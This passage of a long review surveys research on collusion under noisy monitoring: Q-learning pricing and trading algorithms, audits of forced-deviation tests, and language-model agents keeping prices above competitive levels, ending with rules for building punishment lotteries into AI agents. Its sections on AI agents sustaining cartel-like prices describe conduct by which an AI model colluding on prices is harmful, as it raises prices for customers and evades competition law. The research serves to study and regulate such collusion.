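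Subjects in an earlier oligopoly experiment also seem to have given up on punishment. *Collusion with secret price cuts* tested Stigler's problem directly. Players colluded less when they had imperfect information, as the theory predicts, but they seemed to settle on the equilibrium of the one-period game instead of using trigger strategies. Persistently low prices in a cartel's records may therefore come from firms that never managed to agree, rather than from punishment.

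### What talking would have to achieve

Unlike members of real cartels, the Purdue subjects could not meet and talk. Dvorak and Fehrler study communication in noisy repeated games and work out which agreements their players could sustain. One candidate is the punishment described earlier, in which a cheat cooperates for a round while its partner defects. The partner has no reason to waive this punishment, and players could sustain it with perfect monitoring and the payoffs in the experiment.

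An agreement to punish only the suspected defector for one round fails when there is a noisy public signal of each player's action. The player who is supposed to accept the punishment can defect again and hope that the signal wrongly shows cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler fix this by adding a second round in which both players defect. That round hurts both players, even though the signals identify a suspect.

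With private signals, players must tell each other what they saw. As with reports and fines, the agreement must give each player the same expected payoff whether or not its report starts a punishment.

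## Whether pricing and trading algorithms learn to punish

Many of the Purdue subjects stopped cooperating when they could not see clearly what their partners had done. Economists have run similar tests on pricing software. Some firms set prices with programs that learn by trial and error, and competition authorities want to know whether two such programs could learn to keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. Antitrust law in most countries targets communication between firms, so firms whose programs learned this separately might not be breaking the law.

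Researchers can study an algorithm more closely than a cartel because, after training, they can read its complete strategy, force it to cheat, and watch how its rival responds.

### How a Q-learner chooses

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that needs no prior knowledge of the market or of any rival. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that state and choosing the best-looking actions afterward. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

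new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × highest entry in the next state's row)

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose a firm in the earlier duopoly uses last period's price as the state, and its entry for producing 75 after a price of 140 is 210,000. It produces 75, earns 12,000 and sees a price of 160. If the highest entry in the row for 160 is 212,000, then with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 the 210,000 entry rises to about 210,500.

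The program usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current row. It sometimes chooses at random instead, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Random choices become rarer over time. At the rate used in the main experiments below, they make up about 67 per cent of choices after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million.

### Forcing an algorithm to cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners sell competing products. Each chose one of 15 prices based on both prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

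The profit gain measures collusion on a scale from 0 per cent, where firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, where they earn what a perfect cartel would. The algorithms averaged 85 per cent.

Algorithms can charge high prices either because they punish cheating or because they have failed to find a profitable price cut. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their own strategies.

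When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and it typically lowered the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

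None of the algorithms learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that under grim trigger, random experiments would eventually have set off a permanent price war, much as a false alarm does for the throttling agents.

Other results supported Calvano and colleagues' view that the price cuts were punishments. The profit gain fell to 16 per cent when δ was 0.35, and algorithms with no memory of past prices priced almost competitively. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further, which they argue would be hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point.

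### Two Q-learners in a Green–Porter market

Those algorithms could see each other's prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) removed that information. They used the same market as the earlier duopoly, but with a cruder demand shock that sets the demand level at 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each algorithm chooses one of 15 outputs from 70 to 105. Its only evidence about its rival is last period's price, which can take 37 values, so its table has 555 entries. As before, δ is 0.95 and there are 1,000 sessions.

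An extra 20 units from a rival lower the price by as much as a fall in demand from 310 to 290, so a low price can have either cause. To separate the effect of this ambiguity from that of uncertain demand in general, the researchers also ran versions in which demand was certain and versions in which the algorithms could see each other's outputs.

| Profit gain | Certain demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
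|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms see both outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Algorithms see only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

The algorithms gained 76 per cent when demand had two levels and they saw only the price, compared with 84 per cent when demand was certain and they saw both outputs. Uncertain demand lowered the gain by 13.4 points for algorithms that saw only the price and by 4.4 points for those that saw both outputs. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to imperfect monitoring.

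When demand was certain, algorithms that observed only the price did better than those that observed both outputs, although the price contained no extra information. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the price-only algorithms benefited from a smaller table, either because they tried each entry more often or because simpler strategies are easier to coordinate.

The last column uses demand levels from 250 to 350. Imperfect monitoring then lowers the result by about 18 points using the table's figures, or 17 by the researchers' estimate. This comparison is less clean because the algorithms in that column could choose from 27 outputs, compared with only 15 in the versions where demand was certain.

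Noise reduced these algorithms' profits more than it had to. With two demand levels, the price can only be 140 or 160 if both firms produce 75, so any other price means that one of them has cheated. A firm can hide its cheating only by producing exactly 20 units too many, and only when demand is high. It would gain 1,100 by doing so. But if the firms returned permanently to competition after any price other than 140 or 160, it would expect to lose about 11,900, even with a 50% chance of escaping detection.

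Patient firms with long memories could therefore collude perfectly and never punish by mistake, as in Kosenok's duopoly with bounded noise. The same is true with five demand levels. Calvano and colleagues say that even fully rational players could not collude perfectly under imperfect monitoring. This is true of Green and Porter's model but not of Calvano and colleagues' simplified version.

### How punishment ends without a clock

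In Green and Porter's model, firms count the periods of a price war, which an algorithm that remembers only the last price cannot do. If the algorithm produced a high output whenever the last price was low, the high output would keep the price low and the war would never end.

The algorithms solved this problem by making the response proportional. On average, the lower the last price, the more they produced. When one algorithm was forced to raise its output, the other raised its own sharply. The price then recovered a little, which led to a milder response in the next period, and so on until the punishment faded.

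Suppose demand is fixed at 300. Each firm produces 85 if the last price was 130 or more. If the price was lower, each firm adds 0.4 units for every unit of the shortfall. If one firm cheats by producing 105, the price falls to 110. Both firms then produce 93, the price rises to 114, and the shortfall continues to shrink by a fifth each period. The cheating firm gains 500 at first and then loses about 1,580 in discounted profit.

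If the firms instead produced 100 after any price below 130, the price would fall to 100 and stay there.

A temporary fall in demand from 300 to 280 would also lower the price to 110 and start the same price war. Calvano and colleagues found that bad demand shocks alone set off punishments in their experiment. In the forced-deviation test, the punishment was milder when demand was high, because the lower price could have been due to weak demand. When demand was low, no demand shock could explain the price, and the punishment was harsher. They do not report how often the forced deviation was unprofitable.

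In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found another way for algorithms to punish by mistake. When both Q-learners could see the current demand level and were moderately patient, they charged less when demand was high, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts. When only one could see demand, the other responded to its low prices as if they were cheating and started price wars, and both ended up charging low prices all the time.

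Learning takes a very long time in all these experiments. In the journal version of their study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) add the condition that the algorithms have enough time to finish learning. A firm that changed its price every hour would need more than a century to gather a million periods of experience, so it would probably train its algorithm in a simulation first.

### Traders that profit without punishing

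In a noisier market, algorithms can earn collusive profits without any punishment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied traders who know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. When they buy an undervalued asset, its price rises, which reduces their profit per unit. They earn the most together by trading cautiously, but each can gain by trading more aggressively while the others hold back. Random orders from other traders also move the price, so a large price movement is only noisy evidence that somebody has traded too much.

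In the theoretical part of the study, the traders may follow a rule much like those in earlier sections. If the price moves too far, they return to competitive trading with a preset probability and continue it with the same probability in each later period, up to a fixed limit.

Dou and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind works if the random orders are too large or if too few investors trade on price and ignore news about the asset. In the second case, the price closely follows the market's best estimate of the asset's value. Informed traders must then keep their orders small to protect their advantage, and small orders have little effect on the price.

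The researchers then replaced the informed traders with Q-learners. The main experiments used two, each of which observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The sessions lasted between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

With little noise, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously after moderate price movements and aggressively after large ones. Dou and colleagues explain how this can happen without any strategic reasoning:

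- At first the algorithms often act at random, and aggressive trading earns the most against a partner that does so. Both then trade aggressively, and prices move a lot.
- Aggressive trading becomes less profitable now that both do it. Occasional experiments show that caution pays more in periods that follow moderate price movements.
- Once both are cautious in those periods, prices usually move moderately, and the cautious pattern continues.
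- After a large movement, aggressive trading is still each algorithm's best choice. This remnant of the earlier competition now serves as a punishment.

With a lot of noise, the trigger pattern disappeared but the algorithms still made more than competitive profits, because they learned to undervalue aggressive trading. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average, with big swings, and a small one reliably earns 8. A lucky run raises the estimate for large orders above 10, so the algorithm keeps placing them until further results correct the estimate. An unlucky run may lower the estimate below 8. The algorithm then places large orders only in rare experiments, so the estimate stays too low. Both algorithms make this mistake, and each earns more because the other trades less aggressively.

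Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Collusion through triggers | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed traders | Increases | Increases |
| More noise | Decreases | Increases |
| More patience | Increases | Hardly changes |

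Calvano and colleagues suggested that regulators might prevent algorithmic collusion by withholding information about rivals. The trading results suggest that this approach has a limit, at least for Q-learners, because prices can stay distorted even when noise makes punishment impossible.

### An audit of the forced-deviation test

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ask whether the algorithms punish cheating even when they see prices perfectly. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 pricing market, switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. They first confirmed the original result. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

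They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other algorithm still cut its price in response, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market.

A reaction to price rises is consistent with punishment, since a trigger strategy can respond to any departure from the agreed price. But the reaction shows that a price cut followed by a recovery does not establish that an algorithm is responding to cheating.

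Cooperation may not be needed to explain the recovery itself. Once learning has stopped, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually settle at a fixed point or in a cycle. In 89 per cent of the audited pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same fixed point or cycle.

Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 2020, with 92 per cent of their sessions returning to the long-run prices from any starting point. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices would have returned whatever caused the disturbance.

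Training still matters. Prices returned to their earlier level 99 per cent of the time with trained pairs, taking five periods, and 70 per cent of the time with randomly filled tables, taking 14 periods.

The algorithms had also learned to coordinate only with the partners they had trained with. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, trained pairs averaged 0.67. When the researchers matched algorithms from different training runs, without further learning, the average fell to 0.13. This matters if firms train their algorithms in simulations and then deploy them against algorithms they did not train with.

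Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the algorithms kept learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

In another test, the trained algorithms faced an opponent that played grim trigger and started out cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of them undercut it and set off a permanent price war. This is weaker evidence, because the algorithms had never faced such an opponent in training and so had not learned how it would respond.

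### What a single forced cheat can miss

The audit's most important result is that in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one algorithm could have gained by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fixed one algorithm's strategy and calculated the most profitable plan against it, taking all its later reactions into account. That plan would have raised the other algorithm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

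Checking a single period of cheating was enough to test the throttling agents' rule, but it is not enough for a trained Q-learner. The algorithm has rarely experienced the situations that follow a deviation, so its Q-table may give poor guidance there. An agent that cheats once and then returns to its old strategy can lose money even when one that plans its next moves well would gain.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms never try profitable deviations. This resembles the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets, although the algorithms in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study see prices exactly.

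Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported that in about half of their sessions each algorithm played a best response to the other, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation changed one action at a time and then assumed the algorithm went back to its own strategy.

The 2020 article's description is consistent with this. It computes the values by solving a system of linear equations, which is enough to value a fixed strategy but not to find the best one. The article reports an average loss of nearly 2 per cent across all states, including those the algorithms do not normally reach. If that is the gain from one better choice, a deviator that chooses better in every period could gain up to 20 times as much at δ = 0.95.

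Differences in training explain part of the gap. In the main audit, each pair trained for a fixed two million periods, and play restarted from random prices every 10,000. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4 per cent on average, but five pairs are too few for a precise figure.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also object to the forced-deviation test. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarize their argument, strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same price cut and recovery. A proper test would have to check every deviation a single algorithm could make. Den Boer and his co-authors did this for a market with two prices, but in a market with 15, one table allows 15²²⁵ strategies, which is too many to list. The audit avoided this problem by calculating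 the best response directly.

Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in a 2023 article, before the audit appeared. In that article, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion, in which prices are high because the algorithms have not learned that a deviation would be profitable. They classify their 2020 results as genuine because the algorithms reacted when one was forced to cheat and because collusion depended on the discount factor.

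The audit seriously weakens the first argument but does not address the second, since it used only δ = 0.95. Patience also mattered in the trading experiments when the algorithms used triggers, but hardly at all when their profits came from a learning bias. Still, the discount-factor evidence is inconclusive. The 2020 article reports that the profit gain rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, and suggests that changing δ also changes how quickly the algorithms learn. The evidence so far is stronger for the high prices than for the idea that punishment sustains them.

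### The case the critics have not tested

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to simple Q-learners in the 2020 market, where both algorithms see both prices. They did not audit the trading algorithms or the pairs trained in the Green–Porter market, and Epivent and Lambin also ran their test in the 2020 market. The criticism of the forced-deviation test therefore remains untested under noisy monitoring.

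The algorithms in the Green–Porter experiment may have learned something closer to a real punishment rule. On average, they produce more after a low price and less after a high one, so they would not start a price war if a rival cut its output and the price rose. Averaging the strategies in the 2020 market showed no such pattern.

Demand shocks also keep moving the price after the algorithms have stopped experimenting. Pairs in the noisy market therefore keep encountering low prices, which pairs in the 2020 market rarely see once they have settled.

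Noise can also make learning worse, as it did for the trading algorithms. An average strategy may hide large differences between sessions, and algorithms that punish cheating may still do so too weakly to make it unprofitable.

An audit of these pairs would need different tests. Green and Porter's firms also start price wars after weak demand, so such a war would not show that an algorithm lacked a punishment rule. Calculating the best deviation would still be informative, and with only 37 possible prices it would be easier than in the 2020 market. Researchers would also have to compare the profit lost in price wars with the deterrence they provide, as Porter did when he chose the best trigger price for a cartel.

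## How language-model agents punish on noisy evidence

Q-learners have to discover punishment by trial and error, but a language-model agent can be given a trigger rule in plain words, and its training text probably covered cartels and tit-for-tat. Researchers have tested whether such agents follow a punishment rule and whether they punish without being told to. Most of these tests show each agent exactly what the others did, so there is little direct evidence about how they behave under noisy monitoring.

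### Cheating in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapt the forced-deviation test to language-model agents. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and let both markets continue. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Tran and Yu give both markets the same random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. Any difference between the markets should then come from the cheating.

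Suppose two sellers charge 1.81 and, in the copy, one of them drops to 1.63. If the other charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1 per unit. A partial response is weak evidence of punishment, because even a seller that cares only about this period's profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of a rival's cut. Tran and Yu call a response punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut does not raise the profit of the seller that made it.

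Like the original test, the researchers' test forces only one-period cheats, so it would not detect the longer plans that proved profitable against Q-learners. The copies match less closely for models that run on OpenAI's servers, which do not guarantee the same answer from the same seed. Even without a cheat, the two copies agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls to these models, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for models that the researchers ran themselves. This makes the results noisier but should not bias them.

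### Following an instruction to punish

Tran and Yu used two markets. One is the pricing game from the Q-learning experiments, where sellers see each other's exact prices, and the other is a trading market like the one Dou and colleagues studied. In the trading market, the asset's value V is equally likely to be −1.46, −0.60, 0, 0.60 or 1.46, and the random orders from other traders have a standard deviation of 1. The two agents that know V earn the most together if each orders 0.53V, but each orders 0.71V if they compete.

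To check that their test could detect punishment, the researchers told some trading agents to punish. Each agent was instructed to order 0.35 per unit of value V, and to switch to 1.0V if the other had recently ordered clearly more than its share. When the agents could see each other's orders, those running on GPT-5.4-nano, an OpenAI model from March 2026, responded to a cheat by raising their orders by 0.58V, compared with the 0.65V the rule required, and cheating on them lost money. Agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised their orders by 0.34V, and cheating on them roughly broke even.

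Another pair of Qwen3-8B agents saw only the total of all orders, including the random ones. Their instructions were to punish if last period's total had exceeded the agreed 0.7V by more than 1, with the signs reversed for negative values. The total is a noisy signal that both agents see, like the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. The agents together ordered 0.97 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70, although neither had cheated. They showed no significant response to actual cheating, and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu classify this pair as raising false alarms.

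The instructions alone can explain most of this. Random orders exceed 1 in about 16 per cent of the periods in which V is not zero, or 13 per cent of all periods. Each agent then orders 1.0V, which puts the total 1.3V above the agreed level and triggers the rule again about half the time. A false alarm therefore leads to punishment lasting two periods on average, and the agents spend about a fifth of their time punishing. Two agents following the rule exactly would together order about 0.96 per unit of value, almost the same as the measured 0.97.

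The weak response to real cheating is also consistent with a pair that follows its rule. The most profitable cheat raises the chance of an alarm only from 16 to about 33 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a rival that follows the rule would raise its order by only about 0.11 per unit of value on average. The measured response was 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.08, which is consistent with both following the rule and ignoring cheating. A cheater gains about 0.17 immediately, compared with a competitive profit of 0.24 per period, and expects to lose less than 0.05 from the extra punishment.

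Following this agreement more carefully would not have made it work. Two agents that order 0.35V each earn about as much as they would by competing, so they have nothing to lose if cooperation ends. The order was set this low to make cheating easy to see. If the agents instead agreed on 0.53V and punished by returning to 0.71V, the earlier formula would require an alarm with a likelihood ratio above about 2.1. With the same margin of 1, the ratio would be only about 1.5, because the most profitable cheat would add 0.27 standard deviations to the total per unit of value. A wider margin would raise the ratio but, like a lower trigger price in the duopoly, would require a larger threat.

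### Agents without instructions to punish

Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on trading agents that had no instruction to punish. The rival's response was significantly above zero in two of them, about as many as chance would produce. A single test with hidden orders could easily miss a weak punishment, but the estimated average response across all such tests was zero, with a margin of error of 0.002.

Most of the agents had no profitable agreement to defend, so these results do not show that they would fail to defend one. The untrained trading agents earned no more than they would have by competing. Some pairs looked like cartels only because they did not adjust their orders to how much the other traders were ordering. Two Qwen3-8B agents each ordered between 0.80 and 0.93 per unit of value, even as the typical size of the random orders quadrupled. Orders of that size are far too aggressive when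 the random orders are small and more cautious than a cartel's when they are large.

In the pricing game, the only one of nine untrained models to punish was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, running at high reasoning effort. It matched a rival's 10 per cent price cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have cut its price by 0.37 for each unit of the rival's cut. Its agents kept written plans from one period to the next, and one plan included the instruction to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

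The researchers then gave the same plan, prices and history to a GPT-5.2 agent whose prompt told it to care only about the current period. It lowered its price by about 0.40 for each unit of the cut, roughly what current profit alone would justify. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to punish because it values the future, as the theory requires, although this check covered only four cases of cheating in one session. But its punishments rarely supported a cartel. Only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

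The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Other models did so in up to 16 per cent, but none of them retaliated. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B trading agents could send each other one message per period. Most of their messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment, and no agent responded when another cheated.

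Earlier evidence that language models punish relied partly on what the agents wrote. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes how Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents kept prices above the competitive level, tended to follow each other's prices, and often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with one expressing concern about price wars, the agent raised its price. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the two sellers' prices moved closely together, but in many runs they stayed nearer the competitive level than the monopoly level.

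Prices that move together are weak evidence of punishment, because sellers with no interest in the future also follow their rivals. Tran and Yu found that agents running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed each other's past prices about twice as strongly as GPT-4 agents had, even when their prompts told them to ignore future profit. The experiment with replaced plans provides better evidence, but it shows only that an agent that fears a price war charges more, not that it would start one.

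### What training teaches

An agent can learn to avoid punishment without learning to punish. Tran and Yu showed this by training small open models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to play the pricing game. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than average. They trained agents with different partners, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table gives the first run for each training partner.

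| Training partner | Profit of the pair (competition = 1) | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 1.05 | 0.00 | No, because prices are already near the competitive level |
| A tit-for-tat seller | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A seller that often cheats | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

An agent trained against its own copy learned to charge a fixed amount above its cost and ignored its rival. Against tit-for-tat, it learned not to cut its price, because tit-for-tat matched every cut. It never learned to match cuts itself, because tit-for-tat never cut first. Two such agents charge high prices that either could profitably undercut.

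The cheating seller charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The agent learned to copy these cuts. When two copies of the agent competed, each matched the other's cuts, although neither had been trained to enforce a cartel. But the copies held high prices and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs. In two others, they undercut each other into a price war. Even in the successful runs, a cut of up to 5 per cent was profitable, because the copies charged more than the monopoly price and a slightly lower price raised profits for both.

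The agent could have done better against the cheating seller by starting a price war, because a price well below the competitive level would have stopped the cheating for ten periods. None of the language models discovered this unaided. In each of the nine runs, the agent started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn that it was worthwhile. Q-learners discovered the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

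Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen the war. The agent learned to use price wars against the cheating seller in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war. Two copies of the agent settled at a price that the cheating seller never charged, where they went back to matching price cuts, so cheating was profitable again.

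All the agents in these training runs saw prices exactly. Two agents that copy each other's last price would probably do badly if they sometimes misread it, for the same reason that tit-for-tat does. In some runs, after one agent was forced to cut its price once, the two took turns copying the cut even though neither had misread a price.

### Sellers with unequal information

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that differ in how far ahead they look and how much they know about each other. The sellers were agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. Each agent's prompt specified the period over which to maximize its profit.

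Two patient sellers settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about the present, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Both drops match the predictions of a model in which sellers use grim trigger. An impatient seller is more tempted to cheat, and a poorly informed one cannot reliably detect cheating, so its threat to punish is less effective.

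The second experiment is one of the few with imperfect monitoring, but it withholds information instead of adding errors. It shows how collusion weakens when a seller can miss a price cut, but not how agents behave when an error makes an honest rival appear to have cut its price. It also measures prices, not responses to cheating, so the poorly informed seller may have stopped punishing or may have had fewer high prices to imitate.

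Keppo and colleagues justify their focus on prices by noting that high prices harm customers whatever causes them. Tran and Yu argue that the cause matters for the remedy, because an enforced cartel and agents that have misunderstood their market call for different responses. For example, restricting access to rivals' prices should weaken a cartel that depends on detecting price cuts, but it would do nothing about two agents that each charge a high fixed price whatever the other does.

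Prices also depended on the number and type of sellers. Four patient sellers raised prices by 11 per cent and five by only 3 per cent, as Stigler would have expected, but three raised them by 36 per cent, more than two did. A patient language-model agent paired with a Q-learner raised prices by 2 to 8 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, and the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

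### Prisoner's dilemmas with errors

Early studies of language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma disagreed about how forgiving the models are. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models against one another and against people, and found GPT-4 unforgiving. Fontana and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that chose at random, with varying degrees of hostility, according to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models retaliated less than people do.

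Either habit would work poorly with noisy evidence, since the first resembles grim trigger and the second forgives more than generous tit-for-tat allows.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, compared four newer models with and without noise, using the method of a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turns them into programs, which then choose the moves in matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each move has a 10 per cent chance of coming out as its opposite.

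Each program sees the move the other played, but not whether it was intended. A defection is nine times as likely when the other program meant to defect as when it meant to cooperate, the same ratio as for the throttling agents' alarm. As with misread logs, two tit-for-tat programs would end up cooperating only half the time.

The study then simulates evolution among 12 agents, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. In every match, an agent plays a random strategy from the set for its attitude. Agents that score well multiply until all 12 share one attitude. If the population starts with four agents of each attitude, each attitude would win a third of the time by chance. The table averages results over the three ways the researchers prompted the models. The last two rows come from the earlier study.

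| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive attitude wins, no noise | Aggressive attitude wins, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% |

Noise made aggressive strategies more successful for all four newer models, whichever prompt the researchers used. On average, though, these strategies still won no more than the third of runs expected by chance. Noise mainly removed the advantage that cooperative and neutral strategies had had. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies won 52 to 77 per cent of the noisy runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

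In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, noise increased aggressive wins by 13 to 17 points for the four newer models and by slightly less for the two older ones. Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise by the drop in cooperative wins instead. This is a worse measure of the damage, because even without noise the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones. Among the newer models, the drop was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 6 points on average, compared with about 15 each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

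The data provide no evidence that newer models write strategies that resist noise better. They do not establish that newer models do worse either, because the older figures probably come from fewer runs and each model wrote only one set of strategies. The results show that noise helps aggressive strategies, but without knowing how often the programs punished accidental defections, we cannot tell which punishment rules fail.

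### Contracts and mediators

Repeating the game is only one way to support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played each game once, they all behaved selfishly. The researchers then tried four changes to the games:

- The same players meet repeatedly and see one another's past moves.
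- Players change partners but can see a new partner's record.
- Players can let a mediator choose their moves, and the mediator's plan is public.
- Players can sign a contract that makes one pay the other depending on what each does.

Any of the four mechanisms can in theory support an outcome that all players prefer to the selfish one, but contracts and mediators worked best in practice. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models faced varied partners, much as Q-learners could no longer keep prices high when they played against algorithms from other training runs.

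In the repeated games, the players saw each other's moves without error. The table shows that this was also true of most tests in this section.

| Test | What an agent sees of the others' conduct | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Yu, pricing | Exact prices | Perfect |
| Tran and Yu, trading, orders visible | Exact orders | Perfect |
| Tran and Yu, trading, orders hidden | The total of all orders, including random ones | Imperfect |
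| Garra, repeating Fish and colleagues | Exact prices | Perfect |
| Keppo and colleagues, equal data | Past prices | Perfect |
| Keppo and colleagues, unequal data | One seller sees less of its rival's past prices | Imperfect for that seller |
| Akata and colleagues | Exact moves | Perfect |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, no noise | Exact moves | Perfect |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, 10% noise | Exact moves, but not whether the other meant them | Imperfect |
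| Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games | Exact moves | Perfect |

Noise would probably make contracts and mediators even more attractive. Under a contract, as with the throttling agents' fines, the pair would lose nothing on average from false alarms. Agents that use a mediator need even less evidence about each other's moves, because the mediator moves for them. But both arrangements need an outsider, either to enforce the contract's payments or to carry out the mediator's published plan.

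## Building the rule into AI agents when the error rates are uncertain

Agents that have no mediator and cannot enforce a contract can still use a lottery to decide whether to punish. The throttling agents' 7 per cent probability of punishment is right only if the alarm sounds in 5 per cent of compliant periods and 45 per cent of periods with a cheat. Developers have only estimates of those rates, which may be wrong or out of date.

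### How large a margin to leave

Suppose the false-alarm rate is actually 10 per cent. Cheating then raises the chance of an alarm by 35 percentage points instead of 40. More frequent false punishments also reduce the agreement's value to about 1.76. Cheating still gains an agent 1, but the expected loss from punishment is now only 0.82, so both agents cheat and earn 0.

A punishment probability of 8.8 per cent would restore deterrence. Raising it to 10.5 per cent leaves some room for a second error, since cheating would still be unprofitable if the detection rate were just over 40 per cent instead of 45. If the original rates were right, the higher probability lowers V by about 0.06 per period, from 1.875 to 1.82.

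Punishing slightly too rarely can make the whole agreement collapse, while a margin of extra punishment lowers payoffs by a few hundredths per period. The margin is worth having if there is more than about a 3 per cent chance that the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

### How many periods to log

To estimate the false-alarm rate, the designer counts alarms in periods when both agents are known to have complied. To estimate the detection rate, the designer stages cheats, in which an agent exceeds its limit on purpose. A cautious designer then takes a 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate and uses the high end for false alarms and the low end for detection. The table assumes observed rates of exactly 5 per cent for false alarms and 45 per cent for detection.

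| Compliant periods | Staged cheats | Cautious false-alarm rate | Cautious detection rate | Punishment probability | V if the logged rates are right |
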